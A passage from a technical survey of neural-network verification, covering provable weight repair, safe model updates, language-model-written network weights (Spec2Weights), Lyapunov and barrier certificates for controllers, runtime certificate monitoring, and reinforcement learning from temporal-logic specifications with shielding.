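Proving a repair over a whole region is harder in principle than verification, because it requires deciding whether a single weight change works for every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places this problem one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes if the changed weights must come from a finite grid, and in a different class if they can be any real numbers. Rounding a solution to the real-valued problem can therefore invalidate the repair. In the table above, rounding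 (13/15, 2/15) to (0.867, 0.133) raises f(1) to 0.8005, which exceeds the ceiling.

Repairing a controller is more complicated because changing an action also changes the inputs the controller receives later. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) introduces ReachECO, which accounts for these later effects. It can prove the repaired system safe, but the search requires a lot of computation over long horizons, and an unsafe controller may need many patches.

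### Updates that stay in a safe region

Further training may make a repaired network break its specification again. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes in advance a region of weights in which every network meets the specification. If an update leaves that region, the method moves the weights back to the nearest values inside it.

Suppose the two-weight network has weights (1, 0.5). The ceiling holds whenever w is between 0 and 1.02 and a is at least 0.44, because the worst case is 1.02 − 0.5 · 0.44 = 0.8. If training on the original examples pulls the weights towards (1, 0), clamping stops them at (1, 0.44), where f(1) = 0.78. The clamped network does not have to be verified again, whatever data or algorithm produced the update.

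For real networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues apply IBP to intervals of weights instead of intervals of inputs, and gradually widen these intervals while the bound still meets the requirement. The requirement is a minimum average accuracy on an earlier task, so it allows individual mistakes. Because they estimate the average from a sample, they add a safety margin of about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 examples at 99% confidence.

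A large safe region is not always useful, because the optimiser tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output and leave the important weights almost fixed. In one test on handwritten digits, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used a little data from that task to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%. The bounds also become looser in deep networks, and this can freeze the early layers almost completely. The experiments with large pretrained models changed only a final linear layer, so there is no evidence yet that the method can protect a whole language model during ordinary fine-tuning.

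### Weights written from a description

Someone who knows the ceiling and the rule y = x can write down a suitable network without training it:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.8).

This is the two-weight network with the threshold moved to 0.8 and both weights set to 1. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to harder tasks. A language model receives a plain-language specification and writes a Python program that sets every weight of a small network, without training data or gradient steps.

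Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 15 networks for tasks such as 8-bit arithmetic, checking card numbers, recognising a valid Sudoku grid and finding shortest paths. They certified 12 as exact on every input in a stated domain. One of the 12, which calculates the day of the week, needed a correction before it could be certified, because the model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, making every date wrong by one day. They also proved a tax calculator accurate to within $1.90. The last two tasks, decoding noisy signals and detecting motion, have no exact answer, so the researchers compared those networks with the best possible statistical rule.

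For small domains, the proof consists of running the network on every input. That alone would not normally be enough, because Szász and colleagues showed that rounding can make the result depend on the order of additions. Float32, the usual 32-bit number format, can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 2²⁴ + 1. In float32, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is therefore 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1.

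The float-exactness theorem gives a condition under which this can't happen. A unit adds up products of weights and inputs, plus a constant. Each of these terms must be a whole number of steps of size 2⁻ᵉ, with the same e for the whole layer and within the range of the format. If the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 2²⁴ steps for every unit and every input in the domain, no partial sum is rounded. The float32 network then equals the exact one in any order of addition, and a single run over all inputs is a proof.

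For example, if the ceiling is 0.75 and x is a multiple of 1/4 between 0 and 1, the largest total in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.75) is 7 steps of 1/4, far below the limit. But 0.8 has no short binary form, and the closest float32 number is slightly above it. For networks with such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the rounding error instead. The theorem also assumes standard 32-bit arithmetic, so it does not apply if the hardware silently switches to a shorter format for speed.

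Verifying a network on a larger domain requires a way to avoid checking every input. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit card numbers, but verifying the network that checks them meant covering only 145 different intermediate states, which took 0.1 seconds. For shortest paths, a check of the update rule at a single node extends by induction to graphs of any size with edge lengths from 1 to 5. The same proof shows that the network is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond that, although it had passed every test on graphs with up to 200 nodes.

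To rule out memorised answers, the researchers generated 30 new specifications with random tables and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. On the first attempt, 25 networks were certified exact. The other five, all tax schedules, were within $0.11 of the correct value at every whole dollar up to $2 million, but only one was proved to be within $1 for every order of addition. Claude passed the scoring rules on all 30 specifications. Under the same rules, Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, passed on 23, or 25 when it had more time to think and could run its code.

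### What examples leave out

Two theorems in *Spec2Weights* explain why training on examples can fail where writing the weights succeeds. One is about information missing from the data. If an input is zero in every training example, the gradient for its weights is always zero, so more data of the same kind can't teach the network to use it. More generally, if two functions agree on the range of the training data but differ outside it, no learner can use those examples to tell them apart. For example, y = x and y = min(x, 0.8) both fit the four examples of the two-weight network. They differ by 0.2 at x = 1, so any prediction there is off by at least 0.1 for one of them.

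In the day-of-week task, for example, networks trained on dates from 1900 to 2099 were right on 6.7% to 15.4% of dates in other centuries, while guessing would be right on 14.3%. This supports including the specification in training as much as it supports writing weights by hand.

The other theorem concerns the Luhn checksum, which catches typing errors in card numbers. It doubles every second digit, adds the digits of the results to the remaining digits, and requires a total divisible by 10. Variants of the rule double different positions. If the digits are random, someone who knows all but one of them still has exactly a 1 in 10 chance that the number is valid. The theorem shows that, across a large family of variants, the gradient differs by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the numbers get longer, so the gradient contains almost no information about which variant produced the labels.

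After training on 10 million card numbers, networks with the same architecture as the written one were right 49% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The theorem is about telling variants apart, so it doesn't strictly imply this failure on one fixed rule. Gradient descent can learn some exact tasks. With better settings, it learned to check Sudoku grids perfectly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that it could not.

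### From exact rules to photographs

These successes do not extend directly to perception. A language model can write a checksum network because a short rule determines every answer, and the proofs need little computation because the networks use simple weights and few intermediate states. Nobody has such a rule for recognising a stop sign from pixels. Even for the motion detector, the researchers knew the process that generated the moving dots and could derive the best possible answer from it. They did not certify a transformer, or any network for a task that lacks both an exact rule and a known statistical optimum.

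Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that when a complete rule exists, an ordinary program is usually simpler than a network. They see a use for written networks on hardware that runs only networks, or as exact parts of larger models. But a proof that the exact part is correct doesn't cover the learned part. For example, if a camera system misreads one digit of a card number, the checksum network will apply its rule correctly to the wrong number.

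The specification itself can also be wrong or ambiguous. "Follow the input, but never go above 0.8" could mean min(x, 0.8) or 0.8x, and a network could be proved exact for either reading. A proof compares the network with a formal version of the task, but it can't show that this version matches what the person meant. The session that ran the study wrote the reference solutions for all 30 new tasks, whose random tables and parameters left little room for interpretation. A real tax law leaves more room, and someone still has to check the formal version against the law, because a network can be proved exact even if the formal version contains last year's tax schedule.

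## Controllers trained together with a proof of stability or safety

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action. As Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu encounters showed, checking single outputs is not enough, because each action changes the next input. A controller's specification therefore has to cover the closed loop. If x is the state, π the controller and f the rule by which the system moves (its dynamics), the closed loop is

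x_next = f(x, π(x)).

A controller may have to bring a pendulum upright eventually and keep it balanced, or ensure that a drone never enters a building. Such requirements concern the whole future, while a simulation covers one starting state for a limited time. Control theorists solved this problem long before neural networks by looking for a certificate function, which assigns a number to every state and satisfies an inequality at each step. The inequality again has the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(x)", so a verifier can check it.

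### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a chosen state x*, the equilibrium. It behaves like energy that drains away:

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(x_next) < V(x) for every other x.

For example, a system with one state variable might follow x_next = 1.5x + u, where u is the controller's action. Without control, x grows by half at each step. The controller u = −x turns this into x_next = 0.5x. If V = x², then V(x_next) = 0.25x², so V falls to a quarter of its value at each step and x approaches 0 from any starting point.

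Real motors have limits. If u must stay between −1 and 1, the controller can be the small network

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1),

which equals −x between −1 and 1 and stays at the limit outside that range. At x = 2 the next state is 3 − 1 = 2, so the system is stuck, and from any larger x it runs away. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system reaches the equilibrium, is −2 < x < 2.

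Certificates usually cover part of such a region. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use the following condition for all x in a chosen box:

V(x) < ρ implies V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x_next is in the box.

The threshold ρ sets the size of the region, and V must fall by at least the fraction κ at each step. Since V stays below ρ, the next state satisfies the same precondition, so checking one step is enough for all later ones. In the example, κ = 0.19 allows the region |x| < 5/3, and a smaller κ moves the bound closer to 2.

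A barrier function B proves safety. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, require that

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state,
- B is falling over time wherever B(x) = 0.

To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to cross B = 0 on the way up, which the last condition rules out. Suppose x changes at the rate −x, starts with |x| ≤ 1 and must avoid |x| ≥ 2. Then B = x² − 2 is at most −1 at the start and at least 2 in the unsafe states, and where x² = 2 it changes at the rate −2x² = −4. (Some researchers use the opposite signs.)

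### Training against counterexamples

For nonlinear systems, engineers traditionally searched for polynomial Lyapunov functions, which restricts the systems they can handle. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a neural network as V, together with the controller. Their loss averages the violations of the inequalities over sampled states:

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(x*)².

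Gradient descent reduces this loss. Then dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, searches the whole region for a state that violates an inequality. Any state it finds is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. This is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), the same kind of loop that Ouroboros uses for networks in computer systems.

If the loop stops, the inequalities hold at every state in the searched region. dReal sometimes returns a state that only nearly violates them, which is harmless as training data, but when it reports no violation, there is none. Chang and colleagues exclude a tiny region around the equilibrium from the search because V and its rate of change are so close to zero there that numerical errors matter. The inequalities therefore show that the system gets close to the equilibrium, but not that it settles there. *Learning neural controllers for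 nonlinear systems from data* (2026) shows that a levitated iron ball does settle at its equilibrium by separately analysing the linearised system nearby.

Chang and colleagues tested four systems with two to six state variables. For an inverted pendulum, they proved the inequalities for all states within a distance of 6 from the equilibrium, whereas the polynomial method gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. Computation time rose steeply for harder systems. Learning to balance a two-link robot took about 235 times as long as learning to balance the pendulum, and the search for counterexamples took over 700 times as long. For that robot and for a hovering ducted fan, they also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver. Their controllers were mostly linear, and training started from a standard linear design because starting from random values rarely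 produced a good controller.

The loop may never stop. Suppose we require stability on |x| ≤ 3 in the one-variable example. No controller limited to actions between −1 and 1 can bring the state back from x = 2.1, since even u = −1 gives 2.15. The solver will keep finding counterexamples, but none of them proves that the task is impossible. In practice, people stop at a time limit without knowing whether the requirement, the size of the network or the training caused the failure.

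Some of the conditions on a Lyapunov function V can be built into the network. For any function h, V(x) = (h(x) − h(0))² + 0.01x² is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere, so only the decrease of V along trajectories remains to be proved. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses special architectures to build in such conditions. *PolarNet* (2026) also ensures that V has zero slope at only one point. A second such point would violate the continuous-time decrease condition, because V can't be decreasing where its slope is zero.

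### Training on a verifier's bounds

A controller can satisfy the inequality everywhere and still be hard to verify. For example, with u = −x and x between 0.5 and 1, interval bounds put 1.5x between 0.75 and 1.5 and u between −1 and −0.5, so x_next lies between −0.25 and 1. V(x_next) could then be as high as 1 while V(x) could be as low as 0.25, so the bounds don't prove that V decreases, even though it actually falls to a quarter of its value. Splitting the range at 0.65 and 0.85 is enough to prove the decrease. Closer to 0, the pieces have to become smaller and smaller and never reach 0 itself, which is another reason to treat the equilibrium separately.

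Shi and colleagues applied certified training to this problem. Their method, CT-BaB, divides the state space into boxes, uses CROWN-style linear bounds to compute an upper limit on the violation in each, and trains the controller and V to lower those limits. After each pass through the data, it splits each unverified box along the dimension that reduces the loss most. It also uses PGD to search each box for actual violations. Another term in the loss rewards a large region, because otherwise training could satisfy the condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere. After training, α,β-CROWN verifies the result, starting from the boxes that training already split.

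The table compares controllers trained with CT-BaB to controllers trained with CEGIS. The CEGIS controllers are from Yang and colleagues, except the one for the cart-pole, which is from Wu and colleagues. Region sizes are volumes in each system's own units, so they are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the share of the whole box that the CT-BaB region fills.

| System | State variables | Earlier region, verification time | CT-BaB region, verification time | Share of box |
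|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239, 33 s | 505, 1.8 s | 88% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.037, 2.2 min | 1.35, 2.7 s | 8% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 3.29, 1.1 h | 54.4, 49 s | 1% |
| 2D quadrotor, state estimated from measurements | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The last region's volume is 164 times as large as before, but with eight variables this means its width in every direction a little less than doubled. The number of dimensions also partly explains why the regions fill such small shares of the box. A region that filled 1% of a six-dimensional box could still span almost half of each variable's range.

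Training is often slower than with CEGIS. For the last system, it took two hours and ended with over 20 million boxes, 94% of them verified. α,β-CROWN then examined another 2.7 billion boxes to finish the proof. Without the boxes from training, it had not finished after 12 hours.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain for the 2D quadrotor, where the certified-trained model was five times faster to verify than the CEGIS-trained one. Shi and colleagues' times imply a factor of 80 for the six-variable version and 11 for the eight-variable one. Part of their gain comes from reusing the training boxes, but without them the six-variable proof takes 144 seconds, still about 27 times faster than for the CEGIS model. The tutorial doesn't explain why its gain is smaller, so it is clearer that certified training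 speeds up verification than by how much.

### A loss that is itself the proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues went further and removed the separate verifier. They trained a barrier function on sound bounds for all three conditions, so a total loss of zero proves that the system is safe, which a zero DL2 loss on attacked inputs does not.

The condition on B = 0 is the hardest because the set of states where B is zero changes whenever the weights do. At each training step, the method splits the state space into pieces, discards those that provably contain no zero of B, and bounds the rate of change of B on the rest. For B = x² − 2 on [−3, 3], with pieces of width 0.5, only [−1.5, −1] and [1, 1.5] remain. The rate −2x² is at most −2 on both, which proves the condition. The method uses zonotopes, which are sets with parallel opposite faces. The network's linear layers transform them exactly, so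 they give tighter bounds than boxes.

On 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, all ten training runs per benchmark produced a valid barrier, with average times from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On one linear system with eight variables, the method averaged 1 second, while the CEGIS tool FOSSIL averaged 47.7 seconds and succeeded in 80% of runs. But FOSSIL was faster on four of the benchmarks, and on one nonpolynomial system it took 0.1 seconds while the method took 19. The perfect success rate depended on choosing the network and the splitting to suit each benchmark. With the coarsest splitting, no network succeeded on that nonpolynomial system.

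These experiments prove safety for fixed dynamics and don't train a controller. This makes their task easier than CT-BaB's, where every change to the controller also changes the system that V has to certify.

### When the model is wrong

All these proofs are about f, the mathematical model of the system, which CT-BaB assumes is known exactly. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition that replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers don't have to handle sines and cosines. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) also worked with dynamics approximated by a network. A proof for such a model applies to the real drone only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

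Small errors need not matter. If the true system in the one-variable example is x_next = 1.6x + u, the controller u = −x gives 0.6x, and V still falls. Li and colleagues give a general theorem for disturbances w, such as gusts of wind, that stay within known limits. Suppose that, for every state in the region and every allowed w, the next state stays in the box and

V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w),

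where ψ(w) is never more than ν. If ν/κ ≤ ρ, a system that starts with V ≤ ρ stays there.

For x_next = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the inequality holds with κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = 2w². Then ν = 0.02 and ν/κ = 0.04, so the system can't leave |x| ≤ 0.2. This bound is exact, because a constant disturbance of w = 0.1 keeps the system at 0.2. Such a disturbance can prevent the system from settling at 0, so the guarantee is now only that it stays near the equilibrium.

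The theorem handles modest errors well, and the verifier can check its condition directly. However, the disturbance becomes an extra input to the verification problem, which enlarges the search, and someone has to determine the limits on w by measurement. If a broken rotor changes the dynamics by more than those limits allow, the proof no longer applies.

Digital circuits largely avoid this problem, because a circuit's design defines how it moves from one state to the next. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, use neural certificates to prove that hardware designs meet requirements written in temporal logic. The network serves only as the proof and isn't part of the circuit. It defines a set of states that the circuit never leaves, much like a barrier, and gives each of them a whole-number rank. The rank never rises, and it falls at every step that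 would count towards an endless violation. Suppose a counter c starts at 0, goes up by one at each tick and switches on a signal at 60, and the requirement is that the signal eventually comes on. The rank 60 − c falls at every tick until then, and it can't fall forever, so the requirement is met.

Their procedure is again a loop of learning and checking, but it finds the weights with a constraint solver instead of gradient descent. If no weights fit the collected examples, it enlarges the network and tries again, up to a preset limit. The test suite had 634 tasks. On those that combined safety with a requirement that something eventually happens, the procedure was faster than leading conventional tools in 61% of cases, and at least 100 times faster in 43%. On pure safety tasks, it was no better than the best of those tools.

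### More state variables, and cameras

CT-BaB had to split an eight-variable state space into billions of boxes, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that verification may fail altogether for larger systems. They suggest splitting on the network's internal values as well as its inputs.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, reached ten variables by proving a different property, contraction. Any two trajectories of a contracting system approach each other exponentially, so the controller can follow a planned path instead of only settling at a point. They trained a quadrotor controller and its certificate in 644 seconds, for positions up to 10 from the origin in each direction and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. They had to divide only the roll and pitch ranges, into 100 boxes in total. This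 was probably enough because the quadrotor's equations are nonlinear only in thrust, roll and pitch.

But their proof doesn't guarantee that the drone stays in the verified region, or that it returns after leaving. In simulation, some trajectories left the region and the controller brought them back. The method also puts no limits on the control inputs. The ten-variable certificate therefore differs from CT-BaB's eight-variable result in more than size.

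Cameras make proofs harder still, because any proof about the closed loop needs a function from the drone's state to the image its camera will record. No exact formula for that function exists, so researchers build a replacement. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) models how the view shifts as the system moves, in a form that a verifier can bound. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network to generate the image from the state. A wide range of states produces a wide range of images and therefore loose bounds on the controller's actions, so the method splits the range of states into smaller ones.

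The proof covers only the images the replacement can generate, as with the generated road scenes in the verification competition. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) adds that earlier methods of this kind only check finished controllers and can't help train safer ones.

### Checking the certificate during operation

A system visits only a tiny part of its state space, so checking the whole space in advance may be wasteful. With ten grid points per dimension, a system with six variables has a million points to check, while a path as long as one side of the grid needs about ten. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore checks a barrier function while the system runs. At each step, a monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a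 set time, and checks the barrier conditions where they matter in that region. If a check fails, the monitor raises a warning and a backup controller can take over. The monitor needs the limits on the controller's actions, but not a model of the controller itself.

They tested it on a satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and a new control action every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier proved the two smallest barrier networks valid in 50 and 253 seconds, but had not reached a result for a network with eight layers of 16 units after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when predicting 20 seconds ahead. For the eight-layer network, it raised a warning in 164 of 323 simulated runs when predicting 20 seconds ahead, but in only 5 when predicting 4 seconds ahead. The monitor can warn even when the satellite would have stayed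 in the safe region, because the predicted region also contains states that the satellite would never have reached.

This approach makes larger certificates usable, but the guarantee covers only the current run and the next few seconds. It also requires every check to finish before the next step, whereas the published times are averages. If the satellite is close to the edge of the safe region when the warning comes, the backup controller may act too late. The monitor starts afresh from the observed state at each step, but it predicts the next states with a model, so an error in the modeled dynamics can make its predictions wrong too.

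## Reinforcement learning from temporal-logic specifications

The proofs about controllers all started from a mathematical model of the system, but reinforcement learning can work without one. An agent tries actions, observes what happens and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) to collect as much reward as possible. Choosing the rewards is difficult for a task with several parts. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative that many researchers have adopted, in which the user writes the task as a logical formula and software derives the rewards from it.

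The example in this section is simplified from one in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025). A robot in an office building must visit two offices again and again, and it must never be in the conference room while people are using it.

### Requirements about the order of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, describes infinite sequences of states. Its formulas start from simple facts that are true or false at each step. Here these are O1 and O2 (the robot is in office 1 or office 2), C (it is in the conference room) and busy (people are using the conference room). Besides "and", "or", "not" and "implies", LTL has operators for time:

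- "always A" means that A holds now and at every later step.
- "eventually A" means that A holds now or at some later step.
- "A until B" means that B holds at some point, and A holds at every step before that.

The robot's task is then

always eventually O1, and always eventually O2, and always (busy implies not C).

"Always eventually O1" means that at every point in time a visit to office 1 is still to come, so the robot visits it infinitely often. Adding "(not O2) until O1" would make the robot visit office 1 before office 2. A single step in the busy conference room violates the formula. But no finite recording can show that the robot has neglected an office, because it might still go back.

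Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time limits. It also gives each formula a robustness score, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. The score of "d ≥ 1" is d − 1. "And" takes the minimum of its parts and "or" the maximum, while "always" takes the minimum over the time interval and "eventually" the maximum. Suppose the robot must stay at least 1 metre from a doorway for three seconds, and come within 0.5 metres of a desk in that time. If its distances from the doorway, measured once per second, are 3, 1.4, 2 and 4, "always" scores 0.4. If its distances from the desk are 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.3, "eventually" scores 0.2. The whole formula scores 0.2, the smaller of the two. When the time limit is fixed, an agent can use this score as its reward, although only the most critical moment affects it. (The connectives designed for gradient descent were meant to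 avoid that problem.)

### From formula to automaton to reward

In the corridor between the offices, the right direction depends on which office the robot visited last, so its position alone isn't enough to choose an action. An automaton supplies the missing memory. It has finitely many states and moves between them according to which facts are true at each step. Four states are enough for the office task:

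| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| Office 1 next | "Office 2 next" once O1 is true |
| Office 2 next | "Round complete" once O2 is true |
| Round complete | "Office 2 next" if O1 is true, otherwise "Office 1 next" |
| Failed | No way out; any step with both busy and C true leads here |

"Round complete" is the accepting state. The robot satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton passes through this state infinitely often. Automata with this rule are called Büchi automata.

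Some formulas require a guess about the future. For example, if the robot must eventually stay in office 1 forever, whether it has left for the last time can't be determined from its past movements. Researchers therefore use automata with optional jumps, and give the agent an extra action that takes the jump and commits it to staying. Every LTL formula has an automaton of this kind.

The agent then learns a policy on pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the building and q the state of the automaton. As Jackermeier and Abate (2024) explain in *DeepLTL*, software never has to list all the pairs, because it can simply update q after each step. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever q is accepting and 0 otherwise. A standard algorithm such as Q-learning maximises the expected value of

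r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and keeps the sum finite.

### How discounting changes the ranking of policies

Suppose the robot only has to reach office 1 once, and γ = 0.99. The corridor takes 100 steps and satisfies the formula with probability 1. A shortcut through the conference room takes one step, but half the time the room is busy and the robot fails, so the shortcut satisfies the formula with probability 0.5. The corridor's discounted reward is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and the shortcut's is 0.5 · 0.99 = 0.495, so training favours the shortcut. Any γ above about 0.993 would correct this, but with a corridor of 1,000 steps γ would have to exceed 0.9993.

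Alur and colleagues proved that no fixed choice of rewards and discount factor works for all transition probabilities, even if the rewards can depend on the whole history. For some probabilities, the policy with the highest reward is not the one most likely to reach the goal. The designer can't adapt the rewards to the probabilities, because in reinforcement learning nobody knows them in advance.

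Averaging rewards over time instead of discounting them works for reaching a goal once and for avoiding a danger, but not for repeated visits ("always eventually"). If each round earns a reward of 1, a policy that always completes a round every 1,000 steps has an average reward of 0.001. A policy that completes a round every 10 steps, but has a 10% chance of failing at the outset, averages 0.09, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues showed that no single scheme of average rewards handles "always eventually" in every environment, but left open whether one could be tailored to each set of states.

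Other methods change the process as well as the rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces the idea of using LTL in this way to Sadigh and colleagues in 2014. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to the 2014 translation and proposed another, in which the process ends with a small probability 1 − λ after each visit to an accepting state. The agent maximises the probability that the process ends this way.

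The choice of λ can change which of two policies for the office robot ranks higher. The first policy is careless and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the busy room in each round, so it is certain to fail if it runs forever. The second has a 20% chance of failing at the start and never fails afterwards, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.8. With λ = 0.99, the careless policy reaches the end with probability 0.91 and ranks higher. With λ = 0.9999, that probability falls to 0.09 and the second policy correctly ranks higher. Hahn and colleagues proved that every sufficiently large λ gives an optimal policy, but how large it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

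Voloshin and colleagues (2023) discount only the visits to accepting states, not the steps between them. The corridor then ranks above the shortcut again, but the agent has no incentive to be quick, because a corridor of a million steps would have the same value. Jackermeier and Abate prefer to discount every step, accepting a slightly lower probability of success to get faster policies.

### What finitely many samples cannot settle

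Learning directly from an LTL formula, without rewards, is still difficult. The usual standard for a learning algorithm is that it be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any ε and δ, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense in all finite environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always determines whether it holds.

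Their argument uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. Imagine a hall with two jammed doors, each of which opens with probability p per attempt. One leads to office 1 and the other to a storeroom with no way out, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it keeps trying the right door, it will eventually reach the office with certainty, however small p is. Until a door has opened, though, it can only guess. The chance that any door opens in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which leads to the requirement

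N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means at least 161 attempts if p = 0.01 and about 16,100 if p = 0.0001. Since p could be even smaller, no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough. The same argument applies to "never enter the storeroom".

A deadline removes this problem. Suppose the robot has to reach the office within 100 steps. If p is one in a million, neither door is likely to open in time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the probability of success by at most about 0.0001. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, a moderate number of attempts will reveal the right door. The office task isn't PAC-learnable because neither of its parts has a deadline, but it would be if it were changed to "complete ten rounds within 1,000 steps without entering the busy room".

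Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" formulas, and connected this to how fragile those formulas are. A robot that never strays into the busy room satisfies "always" with probability 1, but a robot that strays with a probability of one in a million per step will eventually violate the formula with probability 1. Telling the two robots apart can take millions of steps. Their discounted rewards hardly differ, because such distant steps count for almost nothing.

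These theorems describe the worst-case environment, so the agent may still do well in a particular building. But when Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a version of the two-door problem, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell when to stop training.

### Ways round the limit

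Each workaround relaxes either the PAC standard or the formula. Besides adding a deadline, one can assume some knowledge of the environment. If every possible transition is known to have a probability of at least 0.01, the robot can calculate how many attempts are enough. Another option is to accept whatever accuracy the samples allow. Ashok and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm that returns a policy and a bound on how far it may be from the best one, though the bound can be 1, which is uninformative. Littman and colleagues (2017) instead changed the meaning of the operators so that each applies only for a random length of time.

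Another option is to drop the limit on the number of samples. In 2021, nobody knew whether any algorithm could converge to the best policy for every LTL formula. In 2024, Le and colleagues found one that solves a series of problems with discount factors ever closer to 1. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) works directly with the transition probabilities. In stage k, it assumes that the smallest nonzero transition probability is at least 2⁻ᵏ, and aims for an error and a failure probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ each.

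Suppose the smallest probability is 0.001 and, among policies that always take the same action in the same state, the best beats every worse one by at least 0.01. The assumption is true from stage 10 onwards, because 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.00098. The permitted error is then smaller than the gap between the best policy and the rest, so a policy within that error must be exactly optimal. The chance that any stage from the tenth onwards returns a worse policy is at most 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹ + … = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%. The algorithm is for reaching a goal, but other LTL tasks can be converted into that form. However, a user who doesn't know the smallest probability or the gap can't tell which stage is the first reliable one. The result is much stronger than convergence of the average reward, but it doesn't certify the robot's current policy.

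### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

None of these methods keeps the robot out of the busy room while it is learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore separates the safety requirement from the rest of the task, using a shield that allows only safe actions and leaves the agent free to learn among them. A shield can enforce "always (busy implies not C)", but not the requirement of repeated visits, because no single action violates it.

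Building a shield requires the safety formula and an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. Software combines the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses an action. The software starts with all states that don't violate the formula, then repeatedly removes any state in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no action leading to a remaining state. From the states that are left, the agent can stay safe forever, much as it can inside the boundary of a barrier function. The shield allows an action exactly when it leads to one of these states.

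One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second and up to 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. It has to act this early because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and bring the level from 93 to 99, the highest safe level in the model.

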